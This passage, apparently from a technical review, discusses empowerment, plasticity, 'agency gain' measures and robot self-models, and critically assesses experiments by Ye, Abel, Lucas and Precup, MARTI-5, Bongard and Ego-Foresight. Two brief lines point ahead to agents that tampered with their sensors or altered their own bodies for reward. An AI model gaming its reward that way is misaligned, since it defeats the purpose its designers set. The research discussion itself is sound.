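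The lower bound also works on learned features. *INFOrmation Prioritization through EmPOWERment in Visual Model-Based RL* (2022) calculates it between an action and a later latent state instead of a later image. Anything the encoder discards cannot contribute to the estimate, so what the encoder learns to keep affects which kinds of control the agent seeks.

### A keypad that beats the corridor

Suppose the agent can spend its next two steps either in the corridor or at a keypad. At the keypad, each of its three actions presses a different key, and a screen shows the symbols in the order typed. The nine possible sequences produce nine different screens, so the empowerment is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits, compared with 2.32 bits in the best cell of the corridor. An agent that maximises empowerment will choose the keypad, even if the symbols have no effect on anything else.

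A better estimator would not change this preference, because 3.17 bits is the correct value. Looking further ahead makes the preference stronger. Empowerment in the corridor can never exceed 2.32 bits, because there are only five cells, but ten key presses on a long enough screen give 15.8 bits. The agent prefers the keypad because the screen keeps a record of everything typed. If the screen showed only the latest symbol, empowerment at the keypad would be 1.58 bits and the agent would prefer the middle of the corridor.

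Klyubin and colleagues had already described a case of this kind in 2005, as an illustration rather than an objection. An animal that lived in complete darkness would gain nothing from its eyes, and evolution that selected for empowerment would remove them. If the animal could produce a flash of light, the same selection would keep both the eyes and the flash, whether or not the flash was useful in any ordinary sense.

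Belikov considers it a failure when, for example, a robot learns to write random symbols in a notebook or an agent keeps flipping a switch with many settings. He thinks that all rewards based on information have this weakness and that changing the agent probably cannot remove it. He proposes changing the environment instead. If every action used energy and an agent low on energy moved unreliably, it would have to leave its switch to recharge. Other agents could also interfere with the switch or compete for it.

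These remedies limit how long an agent can stay at the keypad, but they don't make the keypad less attractive, so a recharged agent would have reason to go back. Belikov acknowledges that other agents may behave too predictably to disturb anything, or may divide the toys among themselves. Another agent can even act as a keypad. If one agent sends a random letter and another has a different fixed reply for each letter, the first has log₂ 26, or 4.7 bits, of empowerment without achieving anything useful. Belikov proposes experiments on the energy limits but does not report results.

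A designer could also leave the screen out of the sensor reading, but then someone has to decide which effects matter. The original appeal of empowerment was that it required no such decision. Mohamed and Rezende counted it as an advantage that their agent considered every object in view, which would include the screen.

People may also be drawn to fine control. *Empowerment Gain and Causal Model Construction* (2025) points out that a dimmer dial is more empowering than a two-way switch, and reports that children and adults are sensitive to both control and variety when they choose how to intervene. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) cites experiments in which people associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better when they had more empowerment. But people also have other needs, which give them reasons to stop seeking control, while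 an agent whose only goal is empowerment has no such reasons. The screen does show the agent's key presses accurately, unlike the sensors discussed in a later section, which agents tampered with.

### Agent and environment as mirror images

Most agents react to what they observe instead of fixing their actions in advance, so the mutual information between their actions and the final state can be high even when the actions had no effect. In another of Belikov's examples, a dealer places random cards on a table, and a robot waves left for each red card and right for each black one. After ten cards, anyone can work out all ten waves from the cards. The actions and the final state therefore share 10 bits of mutual information, although the robot has not affected the cards.

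Directed information separates the two directions of influence. From actions *A* to observations *O*, it is

*I*(*A* → *O*) = Σᵢ *I*(*A*₁, …, *A*ᵢ; *O*ᵢ | *O*₁, …, *O*ᵢ₋₁).

Each term measures how much information the actions so far provide about the new observation beyond what the earlier observations do. In the card game this sum is zero, and all 10 bits flow from the observations to the actions.

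*Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) uses directed information to define empowerment as the information that flows from an agent's actions to its observations, and plasticity as the information that flows from its observations to its actions. The paper extends the measure so that it can compare any two periods of the agent's life. An agent has no plasticity if it always does the same thing or follows a fixed plan regardless of what it observes.

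The formal setup begins with an interface, which is a set of possible actions and a set of possible observations. An agent is any rule that turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action, and an environment is any rule that does the same for the next observation. Swapping the labels "action" and "observation" turns every agent into an environment and every environment into an agent. The agent's plasticity therefore equals the environment's empowerment, and the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity.

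In a poker game between Alice and Bob, each player is the other's environment. Alice's bets are Bob's observations, so her influence on him is the same quantity as his responsiveness to her. If she wins more chips, she can make a wider range of bets, and Bob can respond to a wider range.

Abel and colleagues also prove that empowerment and plasticity limit each other. The total information between actions and observations is the sum of the flows in both directions, and it cannot exceed the information that either sequence can hold. Over the same steps, empowerment and plasticity therefore cannot add up to more than the number of steps multiplied by log₂ of the number of actions or of observations, whichever is smaller. For an agent with three actions and at least three observations, the limit over ten steps is 15.8 bits.

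They illustrate this with a mouse in a row of rooms, each with a lever and a light. In the room at one end, the light changes at random and the lever does nothing. In the room at the other end, the mouse controls the light completely. In a simplified version of a room between them, suppose the light follows the mouse's choice half the time and a coin toss otherwise. The light then matches the choice three times in four and carries 0.19 bits about it. The remaining 0.81 bits are new information that the mouse could respond to. The more the mouse controls the light, the less it can learn from it. This limit applies only when both flows of information cover the same period, so an agent can learn from the light at one time and control it at another.

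Plasticity in this sense is narrower than learning. In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity, because its actions fully determine its observations. A robot that learned its way around a fixed maze would therefore have none. If the environment drew the maze at random at the start, the robot's observations would also depend on which maze was drawn, and its plasticity could be positive. Abel and colleagues suggest measuring the effect of observations on an agent's memory or beliefs as an alternative.

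The symmetry also limits how well information flow can distinguish an agent from its environment. Abel and colleagues speculate that a system is an agent if and only if it has both some plasticity and some empowerment. But by their theorem, whenever the system on one side of the interface has both, so does the system on the other, so the mouse and its rooms would both qualify as agents. Something other than the amounts of information has to determine which side is the agent, and in practice the designer chooses when setting up the interface.

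### A Bellman equation for plasticity

Lucas and Precup (2026), in *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, worked out how an agent could maximise plasticity. A Bellman equation expresses the value of a situation as the immediate gain plus the value of what follows. Let *s* and *a* be the previous state and action, *s*′ the state that results, and *a*′ the agent's next action. Their equation is

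*V*(*s*, *a*) = max E[log₂(π(*a*′ | *s*, *a*, *s*′) / *q*(*a*′ | *s*, *a*)) + γ*V*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where the maximum is over policies π, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later gains. The term *q* is the probability of *a*′ before the agent has seen *s*′. Suppose *s*′ is equally likely to be either of two states. If the agent responds to each with a different action, π is 1 and *q* is 1/2, so the gain is 1 bit. If it does the same thing in both, or if *s*′ was certain in advance, the gain is zero.

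Lucas and Precup prove that the equation has exactly one solution and that a policy without randomness can always achieve the maximum. In a test with two states and two actions, the agent ended with about 0.92 bits of plasticity and no empowerment. Its policy determined each action from what it had already observed, so the actions added no information beyond those observations.

In another test, the agent had to choose between a room where it could move wherever it liked and one where every action sent it to a random place in the room. It chose the random room. A curious agent with a television remote has much the same weakness, but it seeks pictures it cannot predict rather than events it can respond to, as the agent in this test does.

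The work is preliminary. The method requires known transition probabilities, and Lucas and Precup tested it only in small worlds with at most 35 states. Policies with the same value in their equation could also differ in total plasticity, so the equation does not fully match Abel and colleagues' definition. Lucas and Precup hope to combine plasticity with empowerment and ordinary rewards so that an agent can balance all three. Without ordinary rewards, balancing plasticity and empowerment might not help much, because the agent could collect plasticity in the random room and empowerment at the keypad and still have no reason to explore the corridor.

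## A small recurrent network that learns which changes it caused

Empowerment describes how much an agent could influence its observations, regardless of which actions it takes. In the preprint *From Prediction to Self*, Ye (2026), an independent researcher, looks at what a network learns from the actions it does take. Ye started with a small network that only predicted a signal, then added an action, a record of past actions and a learned policy, one at a time. The main finding is that a network can use its action to predict the next observation even when its state holds no readable record that it is acting or has just acted.

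### The signal, the network and the control group

The environment is a stream of four numbers, or channels. Each channel is the sum of two sine waves of different frequencies and a little random noise. The action *a* is a single number that changes only the first channel, by 2*a*, so the other three are exogenous.

The network is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a common design that carries a state from one step to the next. Its state has 192 numbers in four groups, and each group averages the network's activity over a different timescale. The latest activity makes up 80% of the new value in the fastest group and 2% in the slowest. An output layer uses the state to predict the next observation. In the training procedure Ye describes, prediction errors adjust the output layer but not the recurrent weights, so the recurrent part mostly combines past inputs in a fixed way.

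Ye compared two groups of networks. In the causal group, the network's state determines the action. In the control group, random noise with the same mean, variance and correlation between successive values replaces the action. The noise still changes the first channel, so Ye cut only the link from the state to the action. The comparison can therefore show what a network gains from producing its own actions, but not whether it detects that actions have effects, because actions have the same effects in both groups.

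### Agency gain

In the later experiments, two output layers read the same state, but only one also receives the action. Ye defines agency gain as

agency gain = error of the layer blind to the action − error of the layer told the action,

where each error is the squared difference between the predicted and actual observations, summed over the channels.

Suppose that both layers predict everything they can. The noise in the channels has a standard deviation of 0.05, which leaves an error of 4 × 0.05² = 0.01. If the actions vary unpredictably with a standard deviation of 1, they add 2² = 4 to the blind layer's error. The agency gain is then 4, or 99.8% of that layer's error. Actions a tenth as large would reduce the gain to 0.04, or 80% of the blind layer's error, although each unit of action would still move the channel as far.

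Agency gain can be zero even for a network with a lot of influence. If the action follows from the state by a simple rule, the blind layer can infer it, because it receives the same state. Ye's action rule makes this less likely. At each step, the network compares four actions (the policy's choice, a little more, a little less, and zero) and takes the one for which the two layers' predictions differ most. This favours actions that are hard for the blind layer to predict, so the rule itself helps to produce the gain. With this rule, the gain was 80.7% of the blind layer's error on the sine waves and 99.5% on a chaotic signal. Ye attributes the higher figure to the chaotic signal's smaller size relative to the actions.

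A positive gain is therefore weak evidence that the network has achieved anything. A separate preprint, *Agency emerges from asymmetric access to motor information*, proposes a nearly identical "agency index" and argues in *Appendix A. Mathematical closure of agency definability* that a positive index follows directly from giving one predictor information that the other lacks. The index can become negative if the informed predictor assumes the wrong delay. In the example above, suppose successive actions are unrelated and the informed layer always adds the effect of the previous action. Its error rises to 8.01, while the blind layer's stays at 4.01, so the gain is −4.

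Agency gain can also be positive when a confounder, rather than the agent, causes the change. For example, predictors trained on the record of the person who could see the traffic light would show a positive gain for the car. Ye acknowledges that the measure is observational and adds a "spike test", which feeds the informed layer a zero in place of the action and divides the resulting error by the normal error. The trained network scored 17.3, which shows that the predictor relies on the action, but a predictor trained on the traffic-light record would rely on it too. The problem doesn't arise for Ye's signal because it has no hidden cause.

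The spike test also depends on the size of the actions. After a first phase of training with random actions, the gain was already 98.8% of the blind layer's error, but the spike test gave only 0.95. Ye originally concluded that the predictor did not yet depend on the action. In a revised version of the preprint, Ye explains that it did, but that the untrained policy's actions were too close to zero for the test to detect this.

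### Recovery after disconnection

The first network with an action had one output layer, which did not receive the action. When Ye disconnected the action, the error on the first channel rose by a factor of 13.8, and the other three channels were unaffected. The network had evidently learned to predict something in the first channel that was no longer there. But any unexpected change to that channel could have had the same effect, so Ye left the action disconnected for 2,000 steps and disconnected the control group's noise for just as long. The causal network recovered to 74.8% of its earlier accuracy and the control network to 57.2%.

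Ye describes this difference as consistent with causal attribution but not decisive evidence for it. Before the disconnection, the two networks had faced different prediction problems. The causal network's state determined its action, so the output layer could learn to predict the effect. The control network could only partly predict the noise from its earlier values. Matching the statistics of the actions does not remove this difference in predictability, which may have affected how well each network recovered.

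### The encoding gap

Ye next tested whether the state contained a record of acting. The action switched on and off in bursts, and a linear probe was used to classify from the state whether the network was acting, had stopped within the last 50 steps, or had been quiet for longer. The probe correctly classified only 12.3% of the steps just after a burst. Its overall accuracy was 70% because the other two conditions were easy to classify.

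The figure was low even though Ye had added an objective that rewarded the network for encoding "recently acted", and this objective did adjust the recurrent weights. Ye calls the result the encoding gap, where the network compensates for its action when it predicts, but an observer cannot tell from its state that it has just acted.

Several attempts to close the gap failed. A stronger action raised recall by 1.9 percentage points, and reading from a slow average of the state raised it to at most 34%. A more complex probe reached only 1.4% recall. Ye takes this as a sign that the information is absent, but a complex probe should be able to do at least as well as a linear one, and Ye attributes the low score to the probe collapsing into giving the most common answer. That explanation and the 34% recall from the slow average suggest that the state held a weak record that the probes recovered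 poorly.

Part of the problem may be that the action pushes the first channel up at some times and down at others, so a slow average of the pushes tends towards zero. To keep a record that it was acting, the network would have to average the size of the pushes and ignore their direction.

### A trace of past actions

The change that worked was to give the network such an average as a fifth input. Ye calls it a proprioceptive trace, although it comes from the command, like an efference copy, and not from a sense of the body's position. The trace is

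τ(*t*) = 0.95 τ(*t* − 1) + 0.05 |*a*(*t*)|.

Recall of "recently acted" rose from 12.3% to 56.5% with the same training objective and amount of training. Ye concludes that the trace turns implicit causal knowledge into explicit self-representation.

However, the trace itself almost supplies the answer. After the action stops, the trace halves in about 14 steps and falls to 8% of its starting value in 50, and those 50 steps are exactly the period the probe has to recognise. A person who saw only the trace could label most steps correctly, because it is high during a burst, falls steadily afterwards, and is near zero in a long quiet period. The experiment shows that the network can carry this input into its state in a form that a probe can read, but not that the network inferred on its own that it had acted. In terms of the two boundaries, Ye changed the designed boundary by adding an observation.

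A fairer test would give another network an equally slow trace of an outside event, such as the peaks in the third channel. If a probe could read "there was a recent peak" just as well, the result would reflect memory for inputs rather than anything specific to the self.

The trace greatly improved the record of acting but did not help the network use its action to predict, which is good evidence for Ye's distinction. The gain from using the action was 80.7% of the blind layer's error with the trace and 81.1% without it.

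Ye also trained a probe to connect the state after a burst with sentences such as "i moved", and the quiet state with "the world changed". It was right 80.1% of the time, compared with 64.4% for the control group, and 83.8% of the time on new sentences such as "i jumped". The trace already marked the condition, and the probe learned to attach a word to it. An earlier attempt to train the network on the word "i" scored zero because the word was rare in the text.

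### Learning to predict before learning to act

Up to this point the policy had been fixed. When Ye trained it together with the rest of the system, the results varied with the policy's learning rate. The alternative was to train in three stages: 100,000 steps of random actions, then 60,000 steps with the policy still fixed and a lower learning rate, and finally 60,000 steps in which the policy also learned.

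| Training | Spike test | Recall of "recently acted" |
|---|---|---|
| Together, fast policy learning | 4.76 | 60.5% |
| Together, medium | 3.98 | 21.5% |
| Together, slow | 2.52 | 40.3% |
| Prediction first, then the policy | 5.58 | 66.3% |

The separate schedule did best on both measures, but its lead over the fastest simultaneous run is small. There is only one figure for each setting, so the lead could be due to chance. The irregular recall figures also suggest that runs varied a lot. In a forum post, *[Endorsement Request] cs.LG*, Ye wrote that simultaneous learning "fails in all configurations", and the first version of the preprint called the order strict. The revised version describes the separate schedule as the most robust route but not the only one, which fits the table better.

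### Retention without the training signal

Ye regards a separate experiment as the decisive evidence. It used a three-channel signal without a trace, and an objective that trained the network to encode whether it was acting at that moment. After training, a classifier could tell from this encoding whether the network was acting with 95.3% accuracy in the causal group and 91.9% in the control group. Ye then removed the objective, froze every parameter and ran the networks for another 5,000 steps. Accuracy was 94.9% in the causal group and 53.9%, close to chance, in the control group.

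According to Ye, a network keeps a self-representation only while it is causally useful, which amounts to a selection pressure on representations. But selection requires the parameters to change, and all of them were frozen during the 5,000 steps, so the control network had not unlearned anything. Its earlier 91.9% may have depended on continual small adjustments to recent data, which stopped when Ye froze the weights. The causal network may have needed fewer adjustments because its action followed from its own state, which made the action's effect easier to recognise. Ye could test the idea of selection by removing the objective but letting the recurrent weights keep learning from prediction errors, so that a useless encoding could fade while a useful one survived.

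The retained encoding also represented whether the network was acting at that moment, not whether it had acted recently. In another experiment, Ye removed the extra objective from a network trained to encode the period just after a burst, and accuracy fell from 80% to 70%.

Ye defines a self-representation as part of the state that improves the prediction of self-caused observations, that a linear probe can read, and that persists without supervision. The term implies nothing about consciousness. Neither encoding clearly meets all three conditions. The trace produced a readable record, but prediction was no better with the trace than without it. The encoding of acting now was readable and persistent, but Ye inferred that it helped prediction from the comparison with the control group.

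*From Detecting Agency to Doing Work* (Han, 2026) partly replicates Ye's findings. Han rebuilt the two-predictor comparison from Ye's released code in another small agent and again found a positive agency gain. Two versions of this agent had almost the same gain, 0.825 and 0.828, but only one could store what it learned in slowly changing parameters. After Han cleared the agents' memory of past episodes, the version with slow learning avoided a harmful action in every run, while the other did so in none. The design made this result almost inevitable, because the second version had nowhere else to keep what it had learned, but it still shows that a high agency gain need not have a lasting influence on behaviour. Han did not test the encoding gap or the retention result, so the evidence for both comes from Ye's experiments, which used synthetic signals and fewer than 100,000 parameters.

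### The alternatives that failed

Ye lists twelve hypotheses that the experiments contradicted. Half of them concern the record of acting or the order of training. The others are these:

| Attempt | Result | Ye's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Let a fully connected network form separate parts for self and world | The parts overlapped about as much as chance would produce | Nothing in training favoured a separation |
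| Recognise another agent's actions from one channel | Under 3% recall | The other agent's effect was too weak to separate from the rest |
| Choose among discrete actions | Successive actions were unrelated | The training signal spread out over the actions |
| Train the policy through prediction errors on a two-dimensional grid | The spike test fell from 2.13 with random actions to under 1.6 | The policy chose predictable actions, mostly in one direction |
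| Predict only what a model of the world left unexplained | The spike test reversed | The network learned to detect stillness |
| Compare possible directions of movement on the grid, with quiet periods | Learning collapsed | There was no action to compare during quiet periods |

The failure on the grid points to a problem in training agents to know their own effects. An agent can reduce its prediction error by always doing the same thing, but then it gets little evidence about what it controls. The policy collapsed in a similar way when Ye trained it to increase agency gain directly, although the forum post had called the measure "directly trainable". The original figures for that comparison were confounded, and Ye corrected them in the revised version but kept the conclusion.

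Particular versions of each idea failed in this small system, but the ideas might still work with a different network or a better-trained probe.

### MARTI-5 and the search for a "self" in the input

Ye decided in advance which channel the action would change, but the agent in *MARTI-5* (Pivovarov and Shumsky, 2025) has to find the part of its input that it controls. It plays the Atari games Pong and Breakout by reading the console's 128 bytes of memory instead of the screen. One of these bytes might hold the position of the player's bat, but the agent isn't told which.

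MARTI-5 has no neural network. It sorts its inputs into groups of similar values and counts how often one group follows another. It first selects the 10% of coordinates that change most, and treats each as a candidate for the "self". For a candidate with value *w* before action *a* and value *w*′ after it, the agent averages

log₂ [P(*w*′ | *a*, *w*) / P(*w*′ | *w*)]

over several thousand steps. The result is the number of bits by which knowing the action makes the next value more predictable. The agent keeps a candidate that reaches 1 bit and deletes the others. The paper also gives a second version of the formula, which uses the probability of the action and the next value together. Taken literally, it would give 0 bits for a randomly acting agent in the middle of the corridor, so the first version is probably the intended one.

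In the corridor, the agent's cell would score 1.32 bits on average and pass the test, while the car would score zero and fail. But the threshold of 1 bit is arbitrary. An agent with only two actions, used equally often, could reach 1 bit only with perfect control, so a single slip would make its own position fail. Like agency gain, the test is observational, so it is most reliable while the agent still acts at random, independently of the ball.

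Once the agent has found its coordinate, it uses that coordinate to choose actions. One set of predictors picks the most valuable next situation, and another votes for the action most likely to move the agent's coordinate to its value in that situation. In the trained model that Pivovarov and Shumsky illustrate, only one candidate survived, and they report that it was the correct one. The coordinate is a controllable feature. The encoding gap doesn't arise because the agent receives its last action as an input and so doesn't need to encode for itself that it has acted.

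After 50,000 games, MARTI-5 lost at Pong by an average of 11.5 points, compared with 20.4 for random play, 15.8 for the previous version of the system and 3 for a human player. In Breakout it scored 50, compared with 31 for the human. Pivovarov and Shumsky write that it outperforms the average human in both games, but by their own figures it did worse than the human at Pong. DQN, a neural-network agent from 2013 with no explicit model of a self, did much better in both games, winning at Pong by 20 points and scoring 168 in Breakout.

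Pivovarov and Shumsky conclude that separating the self from the environment gives an agent an advantage. The improvement over their previous system fits this claim, but they did not test MARTI-5 without its search for a self. They also did not replace the coordinate it found with a random one, as Choi and colleagues did with the character's location in Montezuma's Revenge.

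## Robots that learn models of their own bodies

MARTI-5 looked for the one number in its input that followed its commands, whereas a robot with several joints has to learn how each command moves many parts of its body. It learns a self-model, which is a representation of its own body, state or causal influence. In some experiments, the designers decide in advance what counts as the body, and the robot learns only the body's shape and movement. In others, the robot must first find its body in the camera image.

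### Choosing actions that tell body models apart

In 2006, Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson presented a four-legged robot that worked out its own structure from how its body tilted. It had eight motorised joints, each with an angle sensor, and two tilt sensors. The angle sensors only confirmed that the joints had reached the commanded positions, so only the tilt sensors provided evidence about the robot's shape.

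Each candidate self-model was a simulated body. It could join eight limbs in any flat arrangement, including chains and branching trees. The robot used these candidates in a loop:

1. It moves its joints to an arbitrary set of angles and records the tilt.
2. A random search produces 15 candidate bodies whose simulated tilts fit all the recordings so far as closely as possible.
3. The robot tries out possible actions on every candidate in simulation and picks the action for which their predicted tilts disagree most.
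4. It performs that action, records the tilt and returns to step 2.
5. After 16 cycles, it takes the most accurate candidate and searches in simulation for a sequence of movements that carries the body forwards.
6. It performs this sequence on the floor. If its sensor readings later become unexpected, it starts modelling again.

For example, suppose a robot has three candidate models of its body. They predict tilts of 10°, 10° and 11° when it raises one leg, and 2°, 9° and 20° when it straightens another. Raising the first leg would teach the robot almost nothing about which model is right, whereas straightening the second would count against at least two of them.

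Bongard and colleagues compared this method with two others that used random actions. All three used 16 physical actions and about 250,000 simulations per run.

| Result over 30 runs | Random actions, modelling at the end | Random actions, modelling after each | Chosen actions, modelling after each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that found the right arrangement of limbs | 7 | 8 | 13 |
| Average model error before damage | 9.62 cm | 9.70 cm | 7.31 cm |
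| Average error in the length of the damaged leg | 5.60 cm | 4.55 cm | 2.17 cm |

Most of the improvement came from choosing the actions, since modelling after each random action helped little. The difference between 8 and 13 successful runs could be due to chance, but the reductions in error are large compared with the variation between runs. Even with chosen actions, more than half the runs ended with a model that had the limbs in the wrong arrangement.

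The robot could not compare its model with its real body, but agreement among the candidate models partly indicated accuracy, because runs with more disagreement tended to have larger errors (a correlation of 0.425). The researchers therefore used the model from the run in which the candidates agreed most. They optimised 30 movement sequences on it, and these generally moved the real robot forwards, although not exactly as far as the model predicted. Random movements did not tend to move it forwards.

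The researchers then removed the lower part of one leg. The robot restarted its search from its best model, now keeping the arrangement of limbs and changing only their sizes. The average error was 2.17 cm, which was substantial given that the damaged leg was 9.7 cm long, but the model was accurate enough for the robot to find a new gait that moved it forwards.

This robot learned the shape of its body but did not have to learn where its body ended, because its designers had given it tilt sensors, which a passing person or a television would not affect.

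### The space a body fills

Lipson's group later replaced the simulated limbs with a neural network. In *Full-Body Visual Self-Modeling of Robot Morphologies*, Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2021) trained a network that takes a point in space and the four joint angles of a robot arm, and outputs the distance from that point to the arm's surface. Before moving, the robot can therefore check whether any part of its arm would hit an obstacle.

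The real arm moved at random while five depth cameras recorded its shape. The 7,888 recordings took about 8 seconds each, or around 17 hours in total. The model was accurate to about 1% of the workspace. In a simulated test, a planner used the model to produce 95 paths around a block, and 92 avoided a collision.

The model could also help diagnose changes in the body. A search found the joint angles that best explained the arm's shape in a single three-dimensional view. When the researchers disconnected a motor, the inferred angle of that joint stayed near 90° whatever the command, which revealed the fault. When they attached a plastic stick to the end of the arm, the inferred angles matched the commands, but the arm's overall shape did not fit the model. With 50 new observations and about eight minutes of further training, the model adapted and represented the stick in the same way as the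 rest of the arm. The next section covers agents that altered their own bodies for reward.

*Teaching Robots to Build Simulations of Themselves* (2023), also from Lipson's group, used camera video of two different four-jointed arms as they moved at random. The trained models predicted the three-dimensional shape of each arm. After further training on frames showing only the end of an arm, a model could also predict the position of that part alone.

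Self-modelling takes many samples, as *Damage Adaptation in Seconds for Architected Materials* (2026) points out, but it can handle very large changes to a robot. Methods that adapt the robot's behaviour without a self-model often depend on the damaged robot still moving much like the intact one.

A robot's self-model can produce convincing images of the robot and still predict its movement badly, so image quality is weak evidence that the model has captured what the robot's commands do. Chen and Tan (2026), in *Analytic Robot Self-Model*, compared two models of a simulated seven-jointed arm that differed only in the axes around which the joints turned. One model's axes came from images, and the other's came from measured positions of the end of the arm. The two models' images differed in quality by only 0.55 decibels on a standard scale, and changing the background from white to black reversed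 which model scored better. But the average error in the predicted position of the arm's end was 34.19 mm for the first model and 2.49 mm for the second.

### Predicting the robot's part of the image

Ego-Foresight starts with the whole camera image and has to find the robot in it. Nunes, Dehban and colleagues (2024), in *Ego-Foresight*, added it to existing reinforcement-learning algorithms as an extra training task. It works as follows:

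1. An encoder turns a few camera frames into a list of features and splits the list into a large scene part, *h*ₛ, and a small agent part, *h*ₐ.
2. A recurrent network takes *h*ₐ and the next planned action and predicts the next *h*ₐ. It repeats this for up to ten steps.
3. A decoder combines the predicted *h*ₐ with the original, unchanged *h*ₛ and produces the future frame.

If *x*ₖ is the real frame at step *k* and *x̂*ₖ is the decoder's version, the loss is

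*L*ₑ = E[‖*x̂*ₖ − *x*ₖ‖²],

the average squared difference between them. The encoder also learns from the main algorithm. In DrQ-v2, which learns without a model of the environment, a network called the critic estimates the future reward *Q*(*s*, *a*) of taking action *a* in state *s*. The combined loss is

*L* = E[(*Q*(*s*, *a*) − *y*)²] + β*L*ₑ.

The target *y* is the reward over the next few steps plus a discounted estimate of later reward, and β sets the weight of the prediction task. Nunes and colleagues also extended TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned model. Its main loss penalizes errors in predicting the next features, the immediate reward and the future reward.

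Two parts of the design make *h*ₐ less likely to encode the background. The decoder already receives the still parts of the scene through *h*ₛ, so storing them again in *h*ₐ would not improve the prediction. The *h*ₐ part is also small, with only 32 of the 2,048 features in the DrQ-v2 version, so training uses them for whatever reduces the error most. If the arm's movement changes 300 pixels by one unit each, copying the old scene leaves a squared error of 300, which predicting the arm correctly would remove.

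However, neither part of the design requires *h*ₐ to depend on the actions. Predicting a pendulum that swings regularly across 300 pixels would reduce the error just as much, and the network could do so without knowing the actions. Kooi and colleagues addressed this with a separate forward model for features that change regardless of the action. Ego-Foresight has no such model, and works best when the robot is the most predictable moving thing in view.

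Like the Controlled Effects Network, Ego-Foresight needs varied actions to learn from, so training can start with motor babbling. The robot sets each part of its action to +1 or −1 at random. Babbling lasts 25,000 steps by default with DrQ-v2 and 1,250 with TD-MPC2.

### Gains in learning speed

Nunes and colleagues tested the DrQ-v2 version of Ego-Foresight on 26 simulated tasks. Sixteen came from Meta-World, where a robot arm handles objects, and half of these required a tool. The other ten came from the DeepMind Control Suite. Ego-Foresight improved DrQ-v2's performance in 21 tasks and did not reduce it in any. It improved TD-MPC2's performance in eight of ten tasks and made little difference in the other two.

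They also compared how much each method had learned by the time the best one was close to its peak. For example, if the best method peaks at a success rate of 80%, the 95% threshold is 76%. If it reaches 76% after 400,000 steps, each method's score is its success rate at that point. The final figure is the average of a method's scores at the 95%, 90% and 85% thresholds.

On this measure, the DrQ-v2 version beat CURL, which learns visual features by contrasting images. It also beat SEAR, although SEAR receives an exact outline of the robot from the simulator. It performed about as well as Dreamer-v3, a leading algorithm that learns a model of the whole environment. Some of these methods beat it on individual tasks.

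Ego-Foresight's extra prediction makes each step slower. DrQ-v2 ran at 155 steps per second without Ego-Foresight and 110 with it, so Ego-Foresight has to reduce the number of steps by more than about 29% to save time in simulation. Saving steps matters more on a real robot, where each step takes longer and wears the machine.

It is less certain that separating the robot from the scene caused the improvement, because predicting images might have helped even without the split. The best evidence that the split helped is that a larger *h*ₐ lowered performance, but Nunes and colleagues tested this on only one task, opening a door.

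### A hammer in the agent's part

In the hammer task, once the robot had picked up the hammer, the model began to predict the hammer's movement along with the arm's. The hammer's features also appeared in *h*ₐ. While the robot grips the hammer, the planned actions determine the hammer's movement, so the loss does not train the model to treat it differently from the gripper.

In the door task, the model predicted the arm's motion correctly but predicted that the door would stay mostly still, even though the robot was pulling it open. Nunes and colleagues attribute this error to the door not moving consistently with the robot across episodes. The learned boundary therefore depends on the robot's past experience as well as on what it is holding.

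The evidence that the hammer is included is mostly visual. The researchers also compared a map of the image areas that *h*ₐ influenced most with an outline of the robot. Precision was 0.11 after 5,000 steps, 0.32 after 30,000 and 0.18 after 500,000, when the robot had learned to pick up the hammer. Recall at the same points was 0.35, 0.30 and 0.17. If the outline leaves out the hammer, including it in the map could explain the later fall in precision, but not the fall in recall. Nunes and colleagues describe the figures as only indicative, because they depend on the map's coarse patches and threshold.

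The gains over the other methods were larger on tasks that required tools. This fits the idea that treating a held tool as part of the agent is useful, but these tasks also differed from the rest in other ways. Nunes and colleagues have not yet tested how quickly the model adapts to a new tool.

### Finding one body among two

Most of these experiments assume that the robot is the only body in view. *Proprioceptive-visual correspondence enables self-other distinction in humanoid robots* (Chen, Gao and colleagues, 2026) drops this assumption for a humanoid with 29 joints. A fixed camera watched the robot and one other body, and a segmentation program outlined both bodies without labeling which was the robot.

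One network turns the robot's joint angles and heading into a list of numbers, and another does the same for each outline. The similarity between the lists measures how well each outline matches the robot's pose. An attention function gives most of the weight to the better match. With the researchers' settings, a difference of 0.01 in similarity gives one outline 28 times the weight of the other. Training rewards close matches between joint angles and outlines from the same moment, and penalises matches with outlines from other moments. The other body's pose is unrelated to the robot's joint angles, so choosing its outline makes this matching harder.

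The method chose the robot's body in 99.69% of test images when the other body was a human. In a simulation with two identical robots, it was right 99.50% of the time. Without attention, when both outlines counted equally, accuracy in the human scenes fell to 75.09%.

The robot then learned a three-dimensional self-model from the outlines it had chosen. The model's overlap with the robot's true shape was 0.902 on a scale from 0 to 1, the same as when it was trained on perfectly labelled outlines. When the researchers swapped the two bodies in 10% of the outlines, the overlap fell to 0.867, and a faint extra shape appeared around the other body. When they swapped half, it fell to 0.107. An error in the learned boundary can become part of the robot's model of its own shape.

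Even here, the designers supplied part of the answer. The table lists what each system received in advance.

| System | Signals | Help in separating the robot from its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot of 2006 | Joint commands and tilt | The number of limbs, and sensors that did not record other objects |
| Chen, Kwiatkowski and colleagues | Joint angles and five calibrated depth cameras | A fixed region of space in which everything counted as the robot |
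| Chen and Tan | Joint angles, calibrated cameras and measured positions of the arm's end | Outlines of the robot and the order of its joints |
| Nunes and colleagues | Camera frames and actions | No outline, but a design that suits a mostly still scene |
| Chen, Gao and colleagues | Joint angles, the robot's position and heading, and a calibrated fixed camera | Outlines of two bodies, one of which was always the robot |

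### Mirrors, shadows and copies

A robot's actions affect its mirror image, its shadow and any other robot that copies it. If the robot chose its movements at random, as in the corridor test, all three would correctly count as controllable features, even though none is part of the robot's body. They can therefore be used to test whether a self-model represents only the body or everything that moves with it.

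In *From S3Q Theory to Implementation*, Grinberg, Schleisman and colleagues (2026) propose an architecture, not yet tested, that would label as "self" the objects that share the most information with the motor commands. They point out that this rule cannot fail if the body is the only object that responds to those commands, so a real test needs a second responsive object, such as a tool or a mirror image.

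A robot's mirror image matches its movements exactly and without noticeable delay. Bahrick and Watson suggested that infants may take such a perfect match as a sign of the self. A robot would need other evidence, such as touch, to tell its body from its reflection. It could also notice that covering the mirror removes the image but leaves the joint readings unchanged.

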